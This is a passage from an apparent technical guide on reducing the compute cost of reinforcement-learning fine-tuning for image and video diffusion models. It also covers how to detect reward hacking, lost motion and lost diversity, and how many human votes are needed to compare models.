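Screening also takes compute. Generating 12 images for each of 10,000 prompts, at 25 unguided steps each, takes 3 million passes, or 70% of the total for the FLUX run with four trained steps. Smaller groups take less compute but are less reliable. If the model gets a prompt right 80% of the time, four samples will be all right or all wrong 41% of the time, and the filter will then discard a useful prompt. Screening makes most sense when several runs will use the same prompts.

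The best prompts also change as the model improves. In *Curriculum Group Policy Optimization* (CGPO), Li, Zang and colleagues (2026) update the choice of prompts during training, using the groups of outputs that GRPO generates anyway. CGPO uses a prompt more often if its rewards vary more. For a reward that is simply right or wrong, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is highest when p is 50% and about a fifth as high when p is 95%. Prompts left out of an iteration become slightly more likely to appear in the next one, so CGPO eventually uses them again.

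In a counting test, CGPO at first favoured prompts with three or four objects. It moved to six or seven by about step 1,800 and to nine or ten after step 2,300. A filter based on the starting model could have discarded the hardest prompts before they became useful.

On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, CGPO matched Flow-GRPO's best GenEval score in 160 H100 GPU-hours, half the time Flow-GRPO took. It finished at 96.1%, compared with 94.4% for Flow-GRPO. The training reward also came from GenEval, and the two methods scored nearly the same on the long prompts of DPG-Bench (85.5 and 85.4).

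*ReNCE* (2026), a method for language models, generates answers to more prompts than it needs in each iteration and drops the uninformative prompts. Doing this for images would take a lot of compute. If half the prompts were dropped, the model would have to generate twice as many images for each usable group.

All these approaches narrow the range of prompts. A prompt on which every sample fails may reveal the fault users mind most, and a prompt the model has mastered may help it keep that skill. High variance can also mean that the reward model scores a prompt erratically. CGPO partly protects weak areas by favouring categories with low average rewards. A team that filters only once could set a separate threshold for each category, so that no category disappears.

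### Choosing samples

Even a good prompt produces many average samples, which contribute little to the update. Training on only the best and worst of a larger pool helps, but the version that Xue and colleagues tested took too much compute. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FP4 Explore, BF16 Train*, reduce that compute with a method called Sol-RL:

1. For each prompt, the model generates 96 rough images in 6 steps, using 4-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. A reward model scores them.
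2. The trainer keeps the starting noise of the best 12 and the worst 12, and generates those 24 images again in 10 steps at full precision.
3. The model trains on the 24 finished images with DiffusionNFT.

The sampler is deterministic, so the same starting noise leads to roughly the same layout at either precision. Nvidia's Blackwell processors can handle 4-bit numbers up to four times as fast as 16-bit ones. At that rate, the 96 rough 4-bit images take as long as 144 full-precision passes, and the 24 finished full-precision images take 240, for a total of 384. Generating all 96 at full precision would take 960 passes, or 2.5 times as long. The measured ratios were 2.3 for FLUX and 2.4 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

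The table shows seconds per iteration on eight B200 processors. The 24-image column is an estimate that assumes generating 24 images takes a quarter as long as generating 96, and that the update takes the same time.

| Model | 24 images, full precision (estimate) | 96 images, full precision | Sol-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 136 | 274 | 169 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 353 | 691 | 427 |
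| SANA (1.6 billion parameters) | 46 | 95 | 76 |

Sol-RL matched DiffusionNFT's score 1.91 to 4.64 times as fast, depending on the model and reward, and the paper's headline figure is the highest of these. Rough exploration shortened each iteration by a factor of at most 1.62 compared with generating all 96 images at full precision, and the two versions reached nearly the same HPSv2 score after the same number of iterations. In the best case, therefore, at least a factor of about 2.9 came from training on the extremes, so a developer without Blackwell processors could still get part of the benefit.

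Larger candidate pools bring diminishing returns. The HPSv2 score rose from 0.357 with 24 candidates to 0.362 with 48, 0.366 with 72 and 0.369 with 96. Sol-RL also has to score four times as many candidates as ordinary DiffusionNFT, which adds significant training time if the scoring model is slow.

The rankings of the rough and finished images had an average correlation of 0.93. If the scores follow a bell curve, selecting by rough score preserves about 93% of the reward gap that a perfect ranking would give. Li, Chen and colleagues also report a 97% match for the top four candidates. With 96 candidates, a correlation of 0.93 would normally give a match of about 70%, so they may define a match more loosely.

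Low precision and short sampling can still introduce errors. Training directly on the 4-bit images was unstable because DiffusionNFT uses each sample as a target, so the model learned to reproduce the samples' defects. Regenerating the chosen images at higher precision avoids this, but they are still chosen by scoring the rough versions. The ranking test covered four general scorers. A misspelt word or an extra finger may be harder to judge in a rough image, so a team whose reward targets such faults should repeat the test with that reward.

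Selecting extremes also makes training more likely to use images that the reward model has scored wrongly. Suppose 1% of images get a very high score because of a flaw in the scorer. A group of 24 has a 21% chance of containing at least one, and a pool of 96 has a 62% chance. If the pool contains one, Sol-RL will almost certainly select it. Li, Chen and colleagues measured success with the same kinds of automatic scores and reported no human votes.

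It may be possible to screen candidates without generating any images. In *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, Kim and Mills (2026) trained small networks to predict a preference score from only the prompt and the starting noise. Using these predictions to choose the noise improved the images from several generators, with little extra computation. They tested the method for ordinary image generation, but in a training run the predictor could become less accurate as the generator changed.

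### Sharing the early steps

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BranchGRPO*, save compute by generating the samples for a prompt as a tree. All samples start from the same noise. The path splits in two at the start and again after 3, 6 and 9 steps, each time with different added noise, which produces 16 images. With 20 denoising steps, this takes

2 × 3 + 4 × 3 + 8 × 3 + 16 × 11 = 218 passes,

compared with 320 for 16 separate images, a saving of 32%. The tree also helps to assign credit. The reward for an early branch is a weighted average over all the images that grow from it, so early steps no longer have to share one final score with every later step.

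The table shows results for FLUX.1-dev on 16 H200 processors.

| Method | Passes to generate, steps trained (per sample) | Seconds per iteration | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DanceGRPO, all steps | 20, 20 | 698 | 0.360 | 1.612 |
| MixGRPO | 20, 5 | 289 | 0.359 | 1.594 |
| BranchGRPO, tree only | 13.7, 13.7 | 493 | 0.363 | 1.603 |
| BranchGRPO, some steps untrained | 13.7, 8.6 | 314 | 0.369 | 1.625 |
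| BranchGRPO with a MixGRPO-style window | 13.7, 4.3 | 148 | 0.363 | 1.598 |

The tree alone reduced the time by 29%. The 55% reduction in the abstract also includes skipping updates on some steps, and the abstract's 4.7-fold speed-up includes a moving window like MixGRPO's. The number of passes doesn't fully explain the 4.7-fold speed-up. Judging by the other rows, the iteration should take about 210 to 230 seconds instead of 148, a speed-up of roughly three times.

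Splitting later saves more compute but leaves the samples fewer steps in which to differ. Splits at the start and after 5, 10 and 15 steps cut the time to 340 seconds, but the HPSv2.1 score fell to 0.354. To check for lost variety, Li, Wang and colleagues compared 4,096 images from BranchGRPO with 4,096 from DanceGRPO and found the two sets very similar. The method therefore covers a similar range overall, but the comparison doesn't measure how much the 16 images from one tree differ. Images that separate only after step 9 share nearly half of their path.

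The team also tried updating only on the best and worst images in each tree. This performed competitively by the end of training, but learning was more erratic than when they kept the better image from each final pair, which is another reason to be careful about training on extremes.

On the small version of Wan2.1, BranchGRPO cut the time per iteration from 1,352 to 493 seconds. VBench scores were almost the same for DanceGRPO, BranchGRPO and the original model, so the test supports the time saving but provides little evidence about quality.

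### Using interruptible processors

Interruptible processors are cheap, but the cloud provider can take them back at short notice. Lai and colleagues' system, Spotlight, uses them for generation, which took about half of each iteration for Qwen-Image on four reserved H100s. They suit generation because each image is a separate job, but they are less suitable for the update, which needs fast, stable links between processors.

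In a conventional setup, the interruptible processors sat idle 47% of the time, waiting for the update. Language-model trainers can fill this gap by starting work on short answers while longer ones finish. This helps little with images, which all take the same number of denoising steps and finish almost together.

Spotlight uses the idle time to choose seeds, the numbers that determine the random noise. While the reserved processors update the model, the interruptible ones use the previous weights to generate candidates for the next prompts. Spotlight keeps the seeds whose candidates get the highest and lowest rewards, and the updated model generates the training samples from those seeds.

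The old weights work for this because one update changes the model only slightly, while the seed has a large effect on the image. Lai and colleagues tested five pairs of consecutive models, generating 32 images per prompt from the same seeds with each model. The image rankings within each pair were close, although the published heat maps don't give a correlation. A higher learning rate could make the rankings less similar.

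Spotlight adjusts the number of candidates and the effort per candidate to fit the time available, and any overrun lengthens the iteration by only 2–3%. On text rendering, it needed the equivalent of at least 12 of the 20 denoising steps to keep its scores correlated at 0.8 with the full-quality scores.

The reported cost savings of 1.4 to 6.4 times depend on the baseline:

| Baseline | Processors | Seed search | Cost relative to Spotlight |
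|---|---|---|---|
| RLBoost | 4 reserved, up to 8 interruptible | None | 1.35–2.22 times |
| VeRL-Omni | 4 reserved, up to 8 interruptible | Before generation, which delays the iteration | 1.71–3.62 times |
| RLBoost and VeRL-Omni, reserved only | 12 reserved | As above | 1.92–6.39 times |

Much of the largest saving comes from lower rental prices. At the H100 prices given earlier, 12 reserved processors cost $121 an hour, while 4 reserved and 8 interruptible ones cost $63. The comparison with RLBoost is the best guide to what the seed search adds, because both systems use the same processors. Lai and colleagues also report that Spotlight needed up to four times fewer iterations than RLBoost, but this is hard to reconcile with a cost saving of at most 2.22 times, so the cost figure is safer for budgeting.

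Adding eight cheap, interruptible processors without a seed search cuts generation time to a third but may not save money. If generation took half of each iteration, the iteration would take a third less time, but the hourly price would rise from $40 to $63, so each iteration would cost 5% more. The 47% idle time implies that generation took a larger share, which would lower the cost per iteration by about 24%. A team can check whether it would save money by timing generation and the update on its own model.

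Spotlight also takes a lot of engineering, with about 6,000 lines of code on top of an existing training system. Large images need pairs of processors, and if one is lost, the other can't continue as before. In a simulation based on a real availability record, at least one processor was stranded this way 70% of the time. Spotlight reuses software and weights already on the machine, which cut the time to add a processor from about 120 seconds to 45. A team planning a single 400 GPU-hour run could easily spend more on developers than it saved on processors.

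### Scoring in the background

The Qwen team scores images in the background so that slow reward models don't delay generation. When the generator finishes a batch of images, a separate thread sends them to the reward servers while the generator starts the next batch. The processors compute the advantages once all the scores have arrived.

Suppose generating a batch takes 10 seconds, scoring it takes 8, and an iteration has 12 batches. If each batch is scored before the next is generated, the iteration takes 216 seconds. With scoring in the background, it takes 128 seconds, because only the last batch's scoring adds time. If scoring takes 15 seconds per batch, the images queue up and the total rises to 190 seconds, so the team needs more reward servers.

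Background scoring also adds network connections and servers that can fail during a run. If a server times out and the trainer records a zero, GRPO will treat a good image as a bad one, so the trainer should retry or drop the sample.

### Why the speed-ups don't multiply

The best reported speed-ups for CGPO, Sol-RL, BranchGRPO and Spotlight can't simply be multiplied to give a combined speed-up of about 280 times, which would reduce a 400 GPU-hour run to less than 1.5 GPU-hours. The figures have different baselines, and some include the same saving. Spotlight and Sol-RL both train on the best and worst seeds. BranchGRPO's 4.7-times speed-up comes partly from a shorter training window, which a MixGRPO user already has. CGPO favours prompts whose rewards vary widely, and an ordinary group of samples for those prompts already contains good and bad ones, so searching for extremes helps less.

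Reducing the compute for generation also doesn't reduce the compute for the update. In the FLUX example with four trained steps, the update takes 12 of the 37 units of compute per sample, so even eliminating the compute for generation would reduce the total by a factor of 3.1 at most. With Sol-RL on FLUX, the update takes 90 of the 169 seconds per iteration, so halving the remaining generation time would shorten the iteration by only 23%.

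Some methods also conflict. Sol-RL relies on the starting noise to determine the image, while BranchGRPO starts every sample from the same noise and adds more along the way. To recreate a chosen branch at full precision, a trainer would also have to save the added noise, and neither paper tests this. The safest way to combine methods is to add one at a time in short pilots and compare the GPU-hours, including those on the reward servers, that each version needs to reach the same score.

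## Checking whether the savings damaged the model

A method that reaches a target score in fewer GPU-hours saves money only if people like the outputs at least as much as before. In the FLUX tests described earlier, several methods raised the automatic scores while people rated fewer images excellent. A team therefore needs checks that don't depend on the training reward.

### Why reward models fail on unfamiliar samples

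A reward model learns from a limited set of labelled samples, and its scores are reliable only for similar samples. Suppose the more colourful image won most of the comparisons in a dataset. The reward model learns to give stronger colours higher scores. If the dataset has no garish images, no label shows when colours become too strong, and the score may keep rising after people start to dislike the images.

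Ordinary accuracy tests rarely reveal that a reward model overrates certain images, because the test pairs usually come from the same generators as the training pairs. The problem shows up in online training, which moves the generator toward whatever raises the score. By the formula for the ideal model in DPO, if two images were equally likely before training, the odds of the first against the second become exp((r₁ − r₂)/β), where r₁ and r₂ are their scores. With β at 0.5, an image that the reward model overrates by 2 points becomes 55 times as likely as an equally good image with a correct score.

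Reward models can miss faults that any viewer would notice. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had a visible defect, such as a duplicated limb. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 108 pairs, little better than chance. ImageReward did so in 133, with 7 ties. They then trained Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token instead of denoising them, on several rewards. Defects appeared with every reward and also with a combination of two.

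A larger dataset helps but doesn't eliminate reward hacking. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* uses a reward model trained on about 5 million votes covering more than 100 generators, and still adds a separate penalty for reward hacking. *DiT-Reward* (2026) presents a reward model that predicts human choices better than HPSv3, but in training with Flow-GRPO, both models led to reward hacking at a similar stage, around step 1,020.

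Optimisation methods that save compute can bring the generator to the unreliable region sooner. This can happen when a method learns faster per iteration, because the generator moves further from its starting point in the same number of steps, and a run length borrowed from a slower method can be far too long. Reducing only the compute per iteration leaves the generator's path much the same. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) measured this with RAM, the method reported to cut training steps 50-fold. Within 30 steps, the average difference between images for the same prompt fell from 0.302 to 0.179, while ImageReward, which was not part of the training reward, rose from 0.84 to 1.12. Some savings also remove a restraint on the generator, such as dropping the KL penalty to avoid the extra pass through the starting model.

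### Higher rewards and worse videos

The largest human test of this problem is the set of about 9,600 blind comparisons mentioned earlier. Ye and colleagues at NVIDIA, Stanford and Tsinghua University collected them to test their own method, Data-regularized Diffusion Reinforcement Learning (DDRL). They trained NVIDIA's video model Cosmos2.5 with DDRL, DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO, using VideoAlign as the reward.

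After 256 iterations, people preferred the original model's videos to those of both GRPO methods, although DanceGRPO had raised the reward far above its starting level. One DanceGRPO run and two Flow-GRPO runs with different penalty strengths each won only 4–8% of comparisons with the original and lost 32–84%, with the rest tied. DanceGRPO's videos were often too colourful and stylised, and Flow-GRPO's were blurred or jittery. For a prompt about boiling water in a glass kettle, DanceGRPO raised the reward from 1.18 to 1.80, but the video barely moved.

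DDRL won 32% of its comparisons with the original model and lost 16%. All the percentages in this test are even numbers, which suggests about 50 votes per method. If so, the GRPO methods' losses are too large to be due to chance. DDRL's result is less certain, because two equally good models would produce a split that uneven about 15% of the time.

The main experiment provides stronger evidence for DDRL. Ye and colleagues stopped training with every method after 128 iterations to limit the damage. The table shows text-to-video results for the 2-billion-parameter model. DDRL's lead is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost.

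| Training | Text match | Motion quality | Visual quality | Average reward | DDRL's lead in votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | −0.45 | −0.01 | 0.408 | 22.9 points |
| DanceGRPO | 1.50 | 0.16 | 0.49 | 0.715 | 10.5 points |
| Flow-GRPO | 1.67 | −0.43 | −0.02 | 0.408 | 6.7 points |
| DDRL | 1.76 | −0.19 | 0.24 | 0.604 | – |

Voters compared each model only with DDRL, so we can't tell from the votes whether either GRPO method beat the original at this stage. DanceGRPO had the highest average reward, but its score for matching the prompt fell, while DDRL improved all three scores.

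DDRL led in all 24 comparisons, across two model sizes, two rewards and two tasks. If the votes were spread evenly, each comparison had about 400. With half of them ties, the standard error of a lead is about 3.5 percentage points, so about half of the leads could individually be due to chance. It is harder to explain by chance why DDRL led every time. The voters didn't know which method made which video, but about half of them were co-authors of the paper and may have recognised the baselines' typical faults.

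### Using the original training loss as a restraint

The usual KL penalty compares the model being trained with the frozen starting model on samples that the model being trained has just generated. As those samples become stranger, they look less like anything the starting model was trained on, so its predictions are a poor guide to what is normal. When Ye and colleagues made the penalty ten times as strong as in their main experiment, the measured KL divergence stayed stable, but the videos still developed noisy textures.

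DDRL instead adds the ordinary training loss on stored data. In simplified form, the loss for one denoising step is

L = ‖ε_θ(x̃_t) − ε‖² − A · log p_θ(x_{t−h} | x_t)

The first term measures how well the network predicts the noise ε mixed into a stored video. It penalises updates that would raise the reward by making the network worse at modelling normal videos. This check stays reliable throughout training because the stored videos don't change as the generator does. The second term is the usual GRPO incentive, where A is the sample's advantage divided by β.

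DDRL generates each sample in 20 unguided steps and trains on 10 of them. By the formula from the section on compute, that takes 50 passes per sample without any restraint and 60 with a KL penalty. With the data loss, it takes 80 passes if the loss is computed at every trained step and 53 if it is computed once per sample, at a random noise level. In a 256-iteration test, computing the loss once per sample gave a slightly higher reward for text-to-video (0.636 against 0.627) but a lower one for animating still images (0.143 against 0.180).

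A team without access to the original training data can generate the stored samples with the starting model. Ye and colleagues did this when they used DDRL to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward for text accuracy. DDRL reached 82% accuracy, while DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO both reached about 85%. But people preferred DDRL's images to DanceGRPO's by 53 points and to Flow-GRPO's by 22, because the GRPO models had simplified the scenes around large, central captions.

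The data loss does not fully protect the model. In the CoRe experiments described earlier, ordinary training on real videos slowed the damage from a latent reward model, but the generated videos still lost most of their movement. DDRL's tests measure how smooth the motion is, but not how much the videos move.

### Videos that stop moving

A generator can avoid deformed limbs and flicker by making almost still videos. To check for this when choosing rewards for RVM, their forward-process method, Choi and colleagues trained the small version of Wan2.1 on three reward mixtures and measured VBench's dynamic degree, roughly the percentage of clips with clear movement.

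| Reward | Dynamic degree | VBench overall |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model without guidance) | 54.17 | 76.02 |
| VideoAlign | 2.78 | 71.04 |
| VideoAlign with HPSv3 in place of its visual-quality score | 5.56 | 80.39 |
| The same mixture plus a movement reward | 75.00 | 84.13 |

With the second mixture, the overall score rose by more than four points while nearly all the movement disappeared from the videos. Dynamic degree, which measures movement, is one of seven dimensions in VBench's quality score, so gains on the others can outweigh a drop in movement, and a team that checked only the overall score would have accepted this model.

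Both failed mixtures contained VideoAlign's motion-quality score, but a clip can score well on motion quality without moving much. VideoAlign had done fairly well in the DenseDPO test with frozen clips, so a reward model can pass a test on fixed clips and yet reward a lack of motion once a generator trains against it.

The movement reward uses an optical-flow network called RAFT to measure how far parts of the picture travel between frames. VBench calculates dynamic degree with the same network, so the score of 75.00 is closer to a training score than to an independent result. The guided original scored 65.28, but more movement is not always better, since a prompt for a sleeping cat calls for very little. People would have to judge whether the extra movement suits the prompts.

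### Scores that become targets

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Rethinking Reward Signals in Video GRPO* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applies the law to rewards that combine several scores and describes two ways they fail.

The first is a shortcut that can arise when training simply adds the scores for motion, visual quality and text match. The generator can then raise the total through whichever score is easiest to increase, even if another falls. Flicker or camera shake, for example, can raise a motion score. When Li and colleagues trained Wan2.1 with DanceGRPO on all three VideoAlign scores, motion quality rose from 0.291 to 0.302 and text match from −1.91 to −1.17, but visual quality fell from 3.45 to 3.41.

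The other failure is saturation. As training proceeds, the samples for more and more prompts get nearly equal scores. GRPO magnifies the small differences between those scores, so the resulting updates are mostly noise. In these experiments, a larger reward model delayed saturation but didn't prevent it.

TaRoS, the team's remedy, changes the weight of each score during training. For every group of samples, it calculates a utility g_j for score j, which is higher if the group has reached a set level on that score and if the score still separates the samples. The weights are then

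w_j = exp(g_j) / Σ exp(g_i)

A score that no longer distinguishes the samples loses influence. With TaRoS, all three VideoAlign scores rose above the original model's, including visual quality, which reached 3.50. Total scores on VBench differed little. With VideoAlign as the reward, the original model scored 79.58, DanceGRPO 79.46 and TaRoS 79.84. With the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL as the judge, DanceGRPO scored 79.72 and TaRoS 80.56.

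Li and colleagues also tested whether reward models score some subjects higher than others. They grouped 2,000 real videos by content and compared the groups' average scores. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation relative to the mean, was as high as 55.84 for VideoAlign and only 3.4 for Qwen2.5-VL. Training with a bias like VideoAlign's can push a generator towards the subjects that score well. But low variation alone doesn't make a reward model good, because one that gave every video the same score would have no variation and would be useless for training.

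### Loss of variety and style

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, use a simple model to explain why rewards that score one sample at a time reduce variety. Suppose that a generator produces several distinct types of image for a prompt, that type k makes up a share w_k of the samples, and that its average reward is r_k. Training then changes the shares at the rate

dw_k/dt = w_k (r_k − r̄)

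where r̄ is the average over all types. If two types start with equal shares and one scores just 0.1 higher, the ratio between them grows as exp(0.1t). By t = 30, the favoured type makes up 95% of the samples. People may like both types equally, and the difference may be no more than the reward model's taste in lighting.

In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured the loss of diversity in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained the model on the GenEval rule for 2,000 steps and calculated diversity as the average distance between features of images for the same prompt, extracted with the vision network DINOv3.

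| Training | GenEval (training reward) | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 0.95 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 0.81 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

Without a penalty, GRPO nearly solved the training task, but diversity fell by 29% and the HPSv3 score by 31%. CLIPScore rose slightly, so a team that used it as its only independent check would have missed the damage. The penalty prevented the damage, but the model learned much less in the same number of steps.

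GARDO applies the penalty only to the samples whose rewards look least trustworthy, which are those that rank far higher in their batch on the training reward than on two other scorers, ImageReward and an aesthetic model. Penalising about 10% of the samples was enough. GARDO also gives good samples extra credit if they differ from the rest of their group. It measures that difference with DINOv3, which is also used to calculate its diversity score, so the score of 24.95 is weaker evidence than its HPSv3 score. He et al. have not tested the method on video.

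The choice of which steps to train may also affect variety. DiverseGRPO found that the first third of the denoising steps accounted for about 66% of the variety between samples. The standard KL penalty is weakest in those steps, because it is divided by the sampler's noise, which is greatest at the start. Methods that save compute by training mainly on early steps therefore make most of their updates where variety is easiest to lose. This is consistent with AdaScope's finding that skipping the first few steps preserved variety, but no one has directly compared training on the early steps with skipping them at equal reward.

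*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measures four kinds of diversity separately, in people's identity, artistic style, layout and photographic properties. It found a marked drop in diversity for DanceGRPO and Flow-GRPO despite their high HPSv2.1 scores. Chen and colleagues likewise found that reward-trained versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored higher on preference but had a more uniform style. Illustrators would probably notice that uniformity sooner than people making product photographs.

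### A checking procedure

The checks are most useful if the team sets its limits before training, when it has no finished model to defend.

1. Choose about 200 prompts that cover the subjects, styles and skills users need. Generate eight samples for each with the original model, using the same number of steps and the same guidance as the live service.
2. Generate the same set at each saved checkpoint. Calculate the training reward and at least two scores that played no part in training.
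3. Compare every dimension separately, including the match with the prompt and, for video, the amount of movement.
4. Measure how much the eight samples for each prompt differ, and look at some of them side by side.
5. Calculate the ordinary training loss on a fixed set of real images or clips, with the same noise each time. Investigate if it has risen by 10%.
6. Stop when the reward is still rising but the other measures are getting worse, and go back to the last checkpoint within the limits.
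7. Ask people to compare that checkpoint with the original model, without showing which is which.

At 40 unguided steps, the test set takes 64,000 passes per checkpoint, or about 1.5% of the FLUX run with four trained steps. Testing ten checkpoints would add about 15%, so it makes sense to use fewer prompts for the early ones.

The independent scores should come from different labels and a different type of network where possible. Agreement between two CLIP-based scorers, such as PickScore and HPSv2.1, is only weak evidence that the model is undamaged. Hong and colleagues made a defect checker by using about 200 example images to refine the instructions for an existing vision-language model. It scored the clean image higher in 161 of their 202 pairs. A team could build a similar checker for its own generator's common faults and leave it out of the reward.

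The 10% limit comes from Ye and colleagues, who found that outputs were mostly hacked once a checkpoint's diffusion loss had risen by more than that. If the loss starts at 0.120, the limit is 0.132. Testing 1,000 images at ten noise levels takes 10,000 passes, about 0.2% of the FLUX run. The rule is based on one team's experiments and has no published false-alarm rate, and a deliberate change of style could also raise the loss. The test is less informative for DDRL, which trains to keep this loss low. Ye and colleagues also suggest treating a steep rise in the reward and a sharp fall in its standard deviation as warning signs.

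Early stopping is still necessary even with a better reward. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that training on several rewards at once delayed reward hacking and made it milder, but that shortcuts could still dominate if training ran long enough. Saving checkpoints often adds little overhead, particularly with LoRA, and fast methods need them at shorter intervals.

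To find out whether a cheaper method caused the damage, a team also needs to compare it with a more expensive one at the same reward. In the AdaScope tests, *Explore or Converge?* (2026) trained every method until its aesthetic score approached 6.0, then compared the models on the remaining measures. Comparing them after equal GPU-hours could make the faster method look worse simply because it had raised the reward more.

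### How many votes are enough

Suppose that people really prefer one model's outputs 55% of the time. A team wants an 80% chance of detecting this, and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference between two equally good models. For a true preference p, the number of votes it needs is

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

With p at 0.55, that is 783 votes. The table uses the earlier rate of $30 an hour. It allows 10 seconds to compare two images, and 25 seconds to watch two short clips twice and answer one question.

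| True preference | Votes, excluding ties | Cost for images | Cost for video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52–48 | 4,900 | $410 | $1,020 |
| 55–45 | 783 | $65 | $163 |
| 60–40 | 194 | $16 | $40 |
| 65–35 | 85 | $7 | $18 |

Ties don't count towards these totals. About half of the votes on DDRL's videos were ties. At that rate, detecting a 55–45 preference takes 1,566 votes, which cost $131 for images and $326 for video. The image votes still cost much less than the FLUX run's compute, which was $1,100 to $4,000.

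The calculation assumes that every vote is on a different prompt. Several votes on one pair add less information than the same number spread over different pairs, because people tend to agree about a pair. The 65.3% agreement between ImageReward annotators corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31 between two votes on the same pair. At that correlation, the team would need about 1,750 votes on 350 pairs if it collected five votes per pair, instead of 783 votes on 783 pairs.

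For images, the test is cheaper with one vote per pair. It costs $106, including about 5 cents to generate each pair, compared with $164 for five votes per pair. For video, five votes per pair can be cheaper because the test needs fewer pairs. If each clip takes five minutes on eight A100s at $2 per GPU-hour, generating the 783 pairs for the one-vote test costs about $2,090. That brings its total to $2,250, compared with $1,300 for five votes per pair.

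Adding voters can't make up for too few prompts. Li and colleagues had 65 people judge 20 pairs each to compare TaRoS with the original Wan model, giving 1,300 judgements per question. If everyone saw the same 20 pairs and votes were correlated as before, those judgements carry only about as much information as 63 independent votes. That many votes are enough to support the result for visual quality, where 52% of responses favoured TaRoS and 17% the original, but too few to detect a 55–45 preference.

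A small test can also miss damage to the model. If the votes split 50–50 after 100 comparisons, the true preference could plausibly lie between 40% and 60%. After 783 comparisons, the range narrows to about 46.5–53.5%. The team should fix the number of votes in advance, because checking the result five times as votes come in and stopping at the first significant difference raises the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist from 5% to about 14%.

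Even if votes split evenly overall, the model may have become worse at one kind of output. Testing hands, lettering, artistic styles, group scenes and fast movement separately, with 783 votes for each, takes 3,915 votes and costs about $330 at the image rate. A team that can't afford all five tests should start with whatever its reward model doesn't measure.
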